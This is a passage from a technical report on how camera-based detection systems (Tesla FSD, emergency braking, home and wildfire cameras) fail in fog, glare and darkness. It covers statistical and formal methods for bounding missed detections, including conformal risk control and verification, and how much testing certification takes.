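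Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also defended the company's decision to drop radar, arguing that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio. His post is quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The argument has some merit on a clear day, when radar can contradict a camera that is right. It is weaker in fog, which degrades the camera's signal but hardly affects radar's.

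In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The agency also asked for test results on photon counting and for FSD's performance in each kind of poor visibility.

NHTSA also asked about the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers can more easily miss a real warning.

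Tesla states on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD. Its other public messages have been less cautious, and NHTSA asked the company whether several of them are accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also posted that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to watch the road closely when the cameras are most likely to fail.

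Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation appears to be still open in early December, with no recall announced.

### What nine crashes can't show

The case is good evidence that a widely used monitor can fail in poor visibility without a timely warning. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. If Tesla's cars had covered a billion miles with FSD during the period, and 1% of those miles were in such conditions, nine crashes would mean about one per 1.1 million miles. At 10%, it would be about one per 11 million.

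The data NHTSA requested won't fill this gap. The agency asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and by whether FSD was in use, but not by visibility. It also asked only for mileage from July 2024 onward, after the fatal crash.

Without such a rate, nobody can say whether FSD does better or worse than human drivers, who also crash in fog and low sun. The nine crashes also don't show how often the degradation detector worked, because a driver who took over in time after an alert would normally have no crash to report.

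The investigation also excludes many of the conditions that degrade a camera image. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, and notes that wipers may handle ordinary rain and headlights may handle darkness. A crash on an unlit road on a clear night would therefore probably not count, although darkness caused the largest losses in most of the image tests.

There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

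### Emergency braking by day and by night

Automatic emergency braking is simpler than FSD. It detects a likely collision ahead, warns the driver and brakes if the driver doesn't react. It provides the best comparison between good and poor light because testers can drive the same car at the same dummy by day and by night.

Early pedestrian braking systems did not reduce crashes on unlit roads at night. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, examined nearly 1,500 crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than identical models without it. The researchers knew the lighting for about 650 of the crashes. In this group, the system cut the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light, but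 made no difference on unlit roads at night.

Darkness may not explain all of this, because the system also showed no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, and many unlit roads carry fast traffic. With so few crashes in each group, a small benefit in the dark could also have gone undetected.

However, IIHS's track tests suggest that darkness is a real cause. The institute drove eight small SUVs from different makers at pedestrian dummies in full darkness. On the daytime test's rating scale, seven typically fell from superior, the top rating, to advanced, the second, with high beams, and to basic, the third, with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos, used only radar and did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. Two cars that used only cameras did about as well in the dark as three that combined a camera with radar, so adding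 radar didn't guarantee a better result.

Earlier in 2022, nearly half the pedestrian braking systems that IIHS had tested on 2021 cars had the top daytime rating. When the institute introduced a night rating later that year, only 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top grade, and more than half received a basic rating or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. A good daytime rating therefore did little to predict performance at night, when about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths occur.

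More recent cars do better. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, repeated a 2019 night test for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). A car drove along an unlit track at 25 mph with its low beams on while an adult-sized dummy walked across its path. In 2019, four models hit the dummy at full speed in all 16 runs. In 2025, the latest versions of the same models avoided it in 12 of 20 runs (60%).

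Three of those cars had perfect scores by day:

| Car | Collisions avoided by day | Collisions avoided at night | Distance of first warning by day | Distance of first warning at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 20–23 m | 21–24 m |
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 17–18 m | 7–11 m, or no warning |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 17–20 m | 9–15 m, or no warning |

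All three cars avoided every collision by day, but at night they avoided between 20% and 100% of them. A buyer with only the daytime results couldn't have chosen between the cars.

The distances suggest why. A car at 25 mph needs a little more than 6 m to stop, even under very hard braking. By day the Accord began to brake about 11 m from the dummy. In one night run it detected the dummy too late, began to brake at 5.9 m and hit it at 17.5 km/h. In two other runs it gave no warning and didn't brake. On a benchmark that counts correct boxes in separate images, the late detection would count as fully correct.

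The fourth car, a Tesla Model 3, avoided the dummy in four of five night runs, by less than half a metre each time. It warned the driver about 25 m from the dummy but braked only in the last 4 m. By then it had slowed to roughly 30 km/h, presumably because the driver had lifted off the accelerator after the warning, as AAA's procedure required. A distracted driver might not have done so.

Five runs per car can reveal large differences but are too few to establish a high success rate. A car that avoids only 55% of such collisions would pass all five runs about one time in twenty. The track was also dry and straight, and the same dummy crossed at the same speed each time, so the 60% applies to that situation, not to night driving in general.

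### Reflective clothing can make detection worse

The clothes that make a pedestrian conspicuous to drivers can have the opposite effect on a monitor. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 models at an adult dummy at 25 mph at night. They changed its clothing and the lighting at the crossing. Two of the cars performed badly, as their average reductions in speed with low beams show:

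| Car | Light at the crossing | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

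Federal guidance recommends lighting crossings to 20 lux. Two of the three cars tested did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run except one, when it slowed by more than 80%.

More light didn't always help. The CR-V did better with a white-clad dummy at 10 lux than at 20, and the CX-5 slowed less for white clothing as the light increased, so brightness alone can't explain the results. The researchers suspect that the moving strips interfered with detection, but haven't established how. Bright strips on a dark figure may look unlike the pedestrians in the training images. If so, the camera may have recorded the dummy well enough, but the model failed to recognise it.

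The CR-V had earned the second-highest grade, advanced, in the institute's standard night test. That test uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, so even a rating measured in the dark didn't predict performance with different clothes.

Honda promised to analyse the findings, according to a statement in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025). Later that year, AAA tested the cars with a dummy in a full high-visibility outfit. At night, the 2024 Accord hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs, compared with two when it wore ordinary clothes, while the Camry still avoided every collision. By day, the outfit did not worsen the results, and the four cars avoided 95% of collisions when the dummy wore it, as AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports.

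### Water on the windscreen

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested cars in simulated rain. Cars with emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% of runs at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping systems crossed the lane marking in 69% of runs.

CarPro's *AAA heavy rain affects vehicle safety systems* describes a test in which a nozzle above the windscreen simulated rain and none of the water reached the road. The test therefore measured the effect of water on the glass in front of the camera, but not the effects of rain in the air between the car and its target, reflections from wet asphalt or the longer stopping distance on a wet road. Fog and rain chambers usually do the reverse, so neither kind of test alone shows how a car will perform in a real storm.

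AAA also tested dirty windscreens and recorded no collisions at either speed. This is reassuring for the dirt AAA applied, but it does not show how dirt would affect a camera on the outside of a car.

### Do newer cars avoid crashes in the dark?

Track tests use a few cars and dummies, so crash records from millions of cars are a useful check. The latest are in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers. PARTS linked police reports from 16 states with manufacturers' records of which cars from model years 2015 to 2023 had which systems.

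PARTS calculated the share of crashed cars that had a given system and compared that share across conditions. If half of all cars had pedestrian braking, and it prevented 32% of pedestrian crashes by day but none on unlit roads, equipped cars would make up about 40% of the cars in pedestrian crashes by day and 50% on unlit roads. A rise like this would be a sign that the system works less well in the dark.

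Among 7,447 crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, PARTS found no statistically significant relation between the share of equipped cars and either lighting or weather. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier IIHS study, because the two studies cover some of the same model years and a difference as large as 40% versus 50% should usually be detectable in a sample of this size.

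Newer cars may have improved the average, but better headlights could also explain the result. Cars with pedestrian braking tend to be newer and may have better headlights, which would reduce crashes in the dark even if the braking system did nothing. IIHS accounted for headlight quality, but PARTS doesn't list it among the factors it accounted for. PARTS also couldn't tell whether a system was switched on at the time of a crash, and it describes its study as an indirect examination of how well the systems work.

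PARTS had far more data on collisions with the vehicle ahead, covering 495,253 crashes. Cars with emergency braking were over-represented in crashes on snow, ice and mud but not on wet roads. Snow can block a sensor, but it also lengthens the stopping distance. The camera may therefore have detected the vehicle ahead in many of these crashes, and the crash records can't show whether it did.

### Smoke, traffic and home cameras

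Fixed cameras rarely cause crashes that police investigate, so much of what people know about their failures comes from false alarms. Kristi Buckley, a federal contractor in Houston, was at work when her home camera warned her that the neighbour's house was on fire, but the video showed red brake lights in the dark. The same camera later misidentified a long reflection in her window as a tornado.

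*Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* in Hindustan Times reports these cases, as well as a raccoon that a camera described as a bear and a girl's reflection in a glass door that set off an intruder warning. Wyze, which made Buckley's camera and has more than 13 million users, says its descriptions are usually accurate. These errors are consistent with that claim, because even a very low error rate would produce many false fire alerts across the millions of cameras in use.

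Bad light can cause false alarms as well as misses. At night the camera recorded little more than a red glow from the car's brake lights, so the model had to infer the source. In daylight the camera would also have recorded the car around them.

Wyze and Ring, another maker, say they use customers' responses to alerts to improve their systems. This method can correct false alarms but will rarely correct misses, because a customer can't respond to an alert that never arrived. If a company trains only on these responses, its cameras may send fewer false alarms without getting better at detecting intruders or fires.

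The Californian wildfire smoke monitor that Govil and colleagues tested in 2019 has both a test score and a field record. Only about a fifth of its notifications showed a real fire, because fires are so rare, but it probably made far fewer mistakes per image in use than in the test. It raised 0.66 false alarms per camera a day, which would be one in about 1,100 pictures if each camera took one picture a minute for 12 hours a day. Its error rate on a set of difficult test images was 9%. A test score can therefore overstate the error rate on single images and still leave a fire service unprepared for the proportion of notifications that are false.

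The trial provides no separate figures for haze, low cloud or sun glare, which can affect false alarms and missed plumes differently. Low cloud can look like smoke and cause false alarms, while haze can hide a real plume on a distant ridge. If staff raise the operating threshold to reduce false alarms, the monitor may miss more faint plumes.

Traffic cameras are easier to check, because vehicles pass constantly and a person can count them. Elshebli and colleagues checked their Hungarian highway camera this way and found that it missed at least twice its usual share of vehicles in fog. But they counted from the monitor's own video, so any vehicle that the fog hid completely would be missing from both counts. A count from a sensor in the road would avoid this problem.

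### Why field records mislead

Complaints reveal false alarms much more readily than misses. Land Line reports that an NHTSA investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, opened in 2023, involves 18 complaints that the emergency brakes activated with no obstacle in the way. But NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the Tesla investigation. It learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla.

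Crash counts also leave out the failures that drivers correct. FSD can miss a stopped car in low sun, but there is no crash if the driver brakes in time. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous misses, nine crashes would represent 900 misses. If they came to trust the system and caught only 95, the same 900 misses would cause 45 crashes, even though the cameras and software were no worse.

Switching a system off in bad weather distorts the record further. Suppose a system crashes once per million miles in fog and once per five million in clear weather. If drivers used it for 100 million clear miles and 10 million foggy ones, it would have 20 crashes in clear weather and 10 in fog. If they switched it off for nine-tenths of the foggy miles, it would have only one crash in fog. Someone who counted crashes without miles would conclude that fog was hardly a problem, even though the system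 was still five times as likely to crash per mile in fog. Drivers would probably leave it on where the fog was thinnest, which would make the system look even better.

Crash statistics also depend on which crashes are counted. In a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators point out that Tesla's own safety statistics include a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in sudden glare and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but is left out of Tesla's statistics.

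The senators also warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company may receive no automatic report. Crashes in poor visibility could go unreported more often than others, because a car that doesn't detect an obstacle doesn't brake for it, so it hits harder and is more likely to lose its data connection.

Outsiders can't easily correct for these gaps. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many miles their cars have driven, and the senators criticise Tesla for regularly withholding crash details as confidential. Land Line found 55 documents on the agency's page for the first stage of the Tesla case, and nearly all were fully redacted or were requests for redaction.

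The best remedy is a second record that doesn't depend on the monitor. A fire agency, for example, could compare its cameras' alerts with emergency calls. If callers reported 100 fires within the cameras' view in one summer and the cameras detected 60 of them, that would suggest a recall of about 60%. The true figure may be lower, because haze can hide smoke from people as well, and some fires may be missing from both records. The agency could then sort the fires by visibility. If the cameras detected 48 of 70 fires on clear days (69%) and 12 of 30 on hazy days (40%), the overall figure of 60% would overstate their recall in haze.

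## Can a limit on missed detections be guaranteed in fog or at night?

An operator can guarantee a limit on a monitor's average miss rate in fog or at night, given enough labelled images from the same conditions. The limit won't hold for every image or every night, and meeting it can cause so many false alarms that the monitor becomes useless. The main method is conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to set the operating threshold. Researchers can also prove that a model's answer won't change when software alters an image in a specified way, such as adding haze, but these proofs don't extend to real weather.

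### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that works with any trained model and doesn't retrain it. For a detector in fog, the steps are:

1. Collect n foggy images that the detector did not train on, and have people label the objects in them.
2. For each possible threshold τ, calculate every image's miss fraction, the share of its labelled objects that have no matching box with a score of at least τ.
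3. Average these miss fractions over the n images to get R(τ).
4. Use the highest τ for which n/(n+1) · R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α, where α is the miss budget.

To see why the rule works, suppose we also had labels for the next image the monitor will process. We could then choose the highest threshold that kept the average miss fraction over all n + 1 images within the budget. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that we could swap them without changing the statistics, the next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected miss fraction is also within the budget. In practice we don't have its labels, so the rule uses the worst case, in which the monitor misses everything in the image. This adds the term 1/(n+1) and can only lower the threshold. A lower threshold never causes more misses, so the limit still holds.

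The last step fails for a measure such as precision, which can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can then far exceed its limit.

Rearranging the rule shows that the observed average R(τ) can be at most α − (1 − α)/n:

| Calibration images | 20% budget | 10% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 5.5% | impossible |
| 100 | 19.2% | 9.1% | 0.01% |
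| 1,000 | 19.92% | 9.91% | 0.90% |

With a 20% limit on missed detections, the observed average can be at most 19.2% with 100 images and 16% with 20 images. A 1% limit requires at least 99 images, even if the detector misses nothing in them.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) applied the method to object detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. They point out that the calibration images can differ from the training images, as long as they match the images in use. A monitor trained only on clear days can therefore have a valid limit for fog if its threshold is calibrated on foggy images. Its accuracy in clean conditions doesn't affect whether the limit holds, but a detector that performs poorly in fog needs a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms.

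### How many false alarms does the limit cost?

Taylor and colleagues measured this using YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it. They set a 20% limit on missed detections and compared thresholds calibrated separately for each condition with thresholds calibrated on other images. Their test images came from BDD100K, the American dashcam collection, and DAWN, which contains traffic pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms.

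| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Average miss fraction | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | not reported |
| BDD100K, night | The same night condition | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |
| DAWN, fog | All weather together | 25% | not reported |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |

A 20% limit on missed detections set on clear days did not hold at night, when the detector missed up to 36%. Calibrating a single threshold on mixed weather didn't solve the problem either. Taylor and colleagues repeated this calibration on 200 random splits of the DAWN images, and in 98% of them the detector exceeded the allowed miss rate in fog.

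Separate thresholds kept missed detections within the limit, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Suppose a night image shows ten vehicles and people, and the monitor finds eight of them. With 43 false boxes, only 16% of its detections would be real, and with 117, only 6%. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any box exceeds the threshold would raise one for nearly every image, so an operator would learn almost nothing from it.

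To meet a 20% limit on missed detections, the monitor has to keep many very doubtful boxes. This is partly because the detector never proposed a box for 11% to 18% of the objects, even when the researchers kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. No score threshold can recover those objects, so a 10% limit would be impossible to meet, and a 20% limit leaves little room for other misses.

Other monitors may not need such a low threshold. A detector trained on night images should give real objects higher scores. An operator could also limit the guarantee to objects that matter, such as pedestrians within 50 m. Distant vehicles are usually the hardest to find, so leaving them out could allow a much higher threshold.

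### What the DAWN results cover

The much lower figure on DAWN is hard to apply to a buyer's camera. Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) collected DAWN's 1,000 images by searching Google and Bing for terms such as "foggy" and "sandstorm" and selecting suitable results by hand. Taylor and colleagues split these images at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable. Images from a particular road camera would not be exchangeable with them, because nobody chose those frames for publication or for a dataset.

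Cars also make up 82% of DAWN's 7,845 labelled objects and people only 6%. If every image had this mix, a monitor could miss every person and 14% of everything else and still stay within a 20% limit. An operator who needs to protect pedestrians should calculate the miss fraction for pedestrians alone, which requires enough images of them.

### Setting a price for each miss

Taylor and colleagues propose letting the operator choose the cost directly. The operator sets λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. A second model then estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs p misses, each worth λ false alarms. The monitor should therefore keep the box if

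p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ at 10, it keeps any box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real.

The researchers fitted this second model on 21,831 BDD100K training images. On other BDD100K images, its probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average. But in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes at the 9.1% cut-off were real. The model underestimated how likely these boxes were to be real, so a monitor using it would discard some that were worth keeping.

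They also found that once λ is fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather barely help. The combined penalty for misses and false alarms was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the penalty with a single threshold. In the dark, real objects and false alarms receive similar scores, so any threshold that recovers many more objects also admits many more false alarms. A badly chosen threshold is therefore not the main cause of the extra misses at night.

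This approach doesn't yet guarantee a limit on missed detections. Taylor and colleagues plan to apply conformal risk control to λ in each condition and to compare the whole system with simpler rules. Their results so far support separate thresholds for each condition and the accuracy of the probabilities, but not a guaranteed limit combined with a price chosen by the operator.

### An average can hide dangerous nights

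Conformal risk control limits an average over images. If a monitor misses 10% of objects in thin fog and 60% in thick fog, and 80% of a site's foggy images show thin fog and the rest thick fog, the average is 20%. The monitor would therefore meet a 20% limit while missing most objects in thick fog. Calibrating separately for thick fog would reveal this, but would require labelled images of thick fog.

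The average also gives every image equal weight, however many objects it shows. Suppose a monitor finds the only pedestrian in each of nine images but misses all 20 pedestrians in a tenth image. Its average miss fraction is 10%, although it missed 20 of the 29 pedestrians.

Even the average miss rate can exceed the budget once an operator has chosen a threshold, because the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% budget. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, the model missed 9.87% of the relevant pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over budget. Some of this variation comes from the limited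 number of test images, but the budget is still not a maximum for an operator who calibrates once.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an operator can use the same rule for a stricter target, limiting the share of images in which the monitor misses too many objects. For example, the monitor might miss more than half the objects in at most 5% of foggy images. Most of those images could still come from a single foggy night.

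The budget also leaves out any objects that fog hid from the annotators.

### Choosing the threshold during use

A separate threshold for each condition works only if the monitor can identify the current condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera images, but their estimators couldn't separate fog from other conditions. A visibility sensor or a weather station could help, though its errors would also affect the miss rate.

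The operator can avoid this problem by always using the lowest of the thresholds calibrated for the different conditions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit then holds in all of those conditions. The monitor would, however, use its night threshold during the day as well, so some of the extra false alarms that this threshold causes at night would also occur by day.

Exchangeability must also hold within each condition. A hundred consecutive frames from one foggy morning don't represent a winter's fog, even though they count as 100 images in the formula. The size of the field test therefore depends on how many separate foggy periods an operator needs.

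### Can weights correct for different conditions?

Suppose an operator has 90 clear calibration images and 10 foggy ones, but the monitor will process equal numbers of each. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for this mismatch by weighting each calibration image by how common its condition will be in use relative to the calibration set. Each foggy image gets a weight of 5 (50% divided by 10%) and each clear one 0.56 (50% divided by 90%).

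The rule also gives the next image a weight and again assumes that the monitor misses everything in it. If that image is foggy and the budget is 20%, the weighted average miss fraction across the labelled images can be at most 16%. The limit would be the same with only 20 equally weighted images, although the operator labelled 100, because a few foggy images with large weights provide less evidence than many images with equal weights.

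Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no images like those the monitor will process, because there is nothing to give more weight to. It also assumes that an image would have the same labels during calibration and in use. This assumption fails if a pale plume usually means smoke at one site and mist at the other.

In practice, nobody knows the exact weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from unlabelled images collected during use, then calculating the weights from the probabilities it outputs. They leave a full study of estimated weights to later work. Their proof assumes the weights are correct, so the limit may not hold if the estimates are wrong.

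They also give a bound for the ordinary, unweighted method under any change of conditions:

expected miss fraction ≤ α + Σ TVᵢ

Here TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced calibration image i and its labels and the distribution that will produce the next labeled image. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

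With 100 calibration images and a distance of only 0.002 for each, the bound on the miss fraction rises from 20% to 40%. At a distance of 0.01, it exceeds 100%, so it provides no information. The true miss fraction may be much lower than the bound.

The distances are usually unknown as well. To calculate them, the operator would need to know how likely each possible combination of image and labels is tonight, and can't learn that from a few hundred pictures. If every calibration image came from fog with at least 100 m visibility and tonight's visibility is 50 m, the distance could be 1.

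Taylor and colleagues describe a later method that gives less weight to calibration images thought to differ most from the current one. In a test on artificial data with sudden changes, it reduced the miss fraction from 24.6% to 19.6%, just within the 20% allowed. But its bound also contains unknown distances, so choosing the weights is still a matter of judgement. A smoke network could reasonably give recent images more weight as the seasons change, but it couldn't use those weights to calculate a guaranteed limit.

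### Proving that an answer won't change

Conformal risk control limits the average error on images like those in the calibration set. Certification instead proves, for a single image, that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the model's answer, however rare that change is.

Randomised smoothing does this with a vote. Software makes many randomly altered copies of the image, the model classifies each copy, and the most common answer wins. If one answer wins by a large margin, a small further change can't overturn it. *Position* (2025) gives the size of the largest certified change as

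r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the random changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. The software estimates p₁, a cautious lower limit on the winning answer's share of the votes, and p₂, an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Both come from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

Ordinary smoothing adds noise to each pixel, so it certifies only small pixel changes. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to changes such as brightness, blur and rotation by randomising those properties instead. If the software varies brightness with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the two vote shares are 90% and 10%, the certified brightness change is about 0.38 in either direction.

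The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original model's answer for a single image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. With 1,000 copies per image, monitoring a camera that takes one image a second would require 1,000 model runs per second.

Formal verification covers every variation of an image within stated limits, rather than a random sample. The software calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take across those variations. If the ranges show that the correct answer always scores highest, the proof is complete. If they are too wide to show this, the software splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

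In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. The table compares these with smoothing results from Li and colleagues and from *General Lipschitz* (2023). An image counts as certified if the model classifies it correctly and no allowed change can alter the answer.

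| Source | Allowed change | Share of test images certified |
|---|---|---|
| *General Lipschitz* | Brightness, ±0.4 | 69% |
| *General Lipschitz* | Gaussian blur | 59% |
| *General Lipschitz* | Small shift, blur, brightness ±0.1 and contrast ±5% together | 20% |
| Li and colleagues | Rotation of ImageNet pictures, ±30° | 30.4% |
| Ladner and colleagues | Every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, ±2 brightness steps out of 255 | 60–66% |
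| Ladner and colleagues | Every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, ±8 steps | 35% |

The sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable, because a brightness change affects all the pixels together, while in the last two rows each pixel can change independently. Combining several changes, as real weather does, greatly reduces the certified share. *GSmooth* (2022) found defocus and zoom blur harder to certify than Gaussian blur, which is a concern for a camera that can go out of focus.

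The classifiers trained for ±8 steps were only about 57% accurate on unaltered pictures, while the two trained for ±2 steps were 84% and 85% accurate. The more accurate of these two had the lower certified share, 60% compared with 66%. But the verification software ran out of time on 14% of its images, compared with 7% for the other classifier, so the true order could be different.

### Verifying detectors

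Proofs are harder for detectors, which produce many boxes instead of one label. The 2026 competition included a detection task, but its network was a much smaller version of YOLOv2 that took images of 52 by 52 pixels. The software had to prove that at least one sufficiently confident box would still identify the same object. *ROSAR* (2024) describes verifying full-sized detectors such as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases with limited computing power.

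The allowed changes can also be tiny. *VerifIoU* (2024) tested whether a small network would still locate a runway correctly when brightness rose by at most 0.02. A competition task on camera movement uses shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) presents a method for larger classes of camera movement, but describes robustness to such movement as an open problem.

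The closest example to a working monitor is an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified the detector's second stage, a network with about 92,000 parameters that checks small infrared crops for new fires. They asked whether it would detect a fire at any position within a pixel, and with any sensor blur and fire intensity in the expected range.

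With a limit of four hours per query, the software proved this for 548 background images, found a counterexample for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. It reached an answer for 38% of the images, and successful proofs took more than two hours on average. The blur came from a neural network that imitates the manufacturer's model. The researchers checked that its errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but have not yet verified the network.

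They also tested whether making a fire up to twice as intense could reduce the detector's confidence, and found that it could in 877 of 2,011 cases (44%). The score might still have stayed above the alarm threshold in many of these cases, but this behaviour could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary accuracy test. The team uses such counterexamples to decide which kinds of image to add to the training data.

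### A fog formula is not fog

Computed haze is easier to verify than independent changes to every pixel, because a single number controls the whole image. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, used the formula

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

where ε runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for solid haze. This is the Koschmieder model with the same transmission everywhere. They verified two small classifiers on 30 pictures of one type of speed sign, each 32 by 32 pixels.

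The first classifier identified one sign correctly until ε reached 0.451, while the second failed at 0.225. Under the Koschmieder model, these values correspond to viewing the sign from about 40 m and 17 m away in fog with 200 m visibility. Yet both classifiers had the same tolerance of 0.002 for independent pixel changes. A certified tolerance for pixel noise can therefore be a poor guide to tolerance for haze, even when the haze is simulated.

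The proof is valid for those pictures, classifiers and haze formula. Uniform haze is a reasonable approximation for a close-up of a sign, since the whole sign is at nearly the same distance. But objects in a street scene are at different distances, which the formula does not account for. Like other methods of computing fog, it also leaves out lamps and realistic camera noise. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze requires more complex models.

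Adding a margin for these differences could make a proof more relevant. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) shows how to verify a classifier against a brightness change combined with independent noise in each pixel, and the same idea could apply to haze. The proof would then cover any real foggy image in which every pixel was within the margin of the formula's prediction. But current proofs typically let each pixel vary independently by only a few brightness steps, and a single raindrop on the lens can change many pixels by far more.

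According to Taylor and colleagues, the developers of DA-Detect, a method for adapting detectors to fog, reported that it raised mAP50 from 23.4 to 42.3 on Foggy Cityscapes, which uses computed fog. When Taylor and colleagues tested it on real fog from DAWN, it scored 20.4, while the comparison detector scored 21.4. The two collections also differ in their roads, cameras and objects, so the fog formula may not explain the whole difference. Still, a large gain in computed fog did not carry over to these real images, and there is no assurance that a proof based on a similar formula would carry over any better.

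## How much testing does it take to certify a monitor for bad conditions?

An assessor needs 299 separate foggy events without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 99% of intruders in fog. Every other condition, such as an unlit night or a low sun, needs its own set of events. None of the main rules and standards requires that much evidence for bad weather. The US rule on emergency braking sets a firm limit for darkness, but its tests exclude fog, rain and low sun.

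### Dividing the job into conditions

An assessor starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, light, weather, speeds) in which a system should work. For example, a depot owner might want a camera monitor to watch a fence 80 m away, day and night, whenever visibility is at least 100 m, and pay a guard to patrol in thicker fog. The test can then leave out fog that cuts visibility below 100 m, but only because the guard watches the fence in those conditions.

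The assessor then divides the domain by measurement, because a word like "fog" covers too much. By the Koschmieder model, an intruder at this fence keeps the following shares of contrast:

| Visibility | Contrast kept at 80 m |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 79% |
| 200 m | 30% |
| 100 m | 9% |
| 50 m | 0.8% |

If any visibility below 1 km counted as fog, the whole test could be run in mist that removes little more than a fifth of the contrast. Instruments beside the fence can record visibility and light during every event. Testing three visibility bands (above 1 km, 200 m to 1 km, and 100 m to 200 m) by day, at night with the yard lights on, and at night with them off gives nine conditions. Low sun is a tenth, and the assessor can predict it from the date, the time and the camera's direction.

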